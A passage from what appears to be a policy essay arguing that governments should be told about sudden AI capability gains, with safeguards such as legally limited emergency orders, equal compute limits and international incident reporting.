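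Keeping officials uninformed would not remove these dangers. The company would still have the capability, and Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to the best models could use them against public institutions. A government that found out late might also react more harshly. The risk of abuse is therefore a better reason to control what officials can do than to hide the gain from them.

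Some safeguards could be fairly simple. ARI would let only senior officials named in law issue an emergency order, and a court would review any extension. In this respect, the AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power to individual risk assessments, because a limit that applies equally to every leading company is harder to turn against one the government dislikes. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and agree on how to report early signs of a takeoff, so that rivals are less likely to strike out of fear. Such agreements would take time to negotiate, and governments would have little reason to trust one first proposed after a secret gain had come to light.
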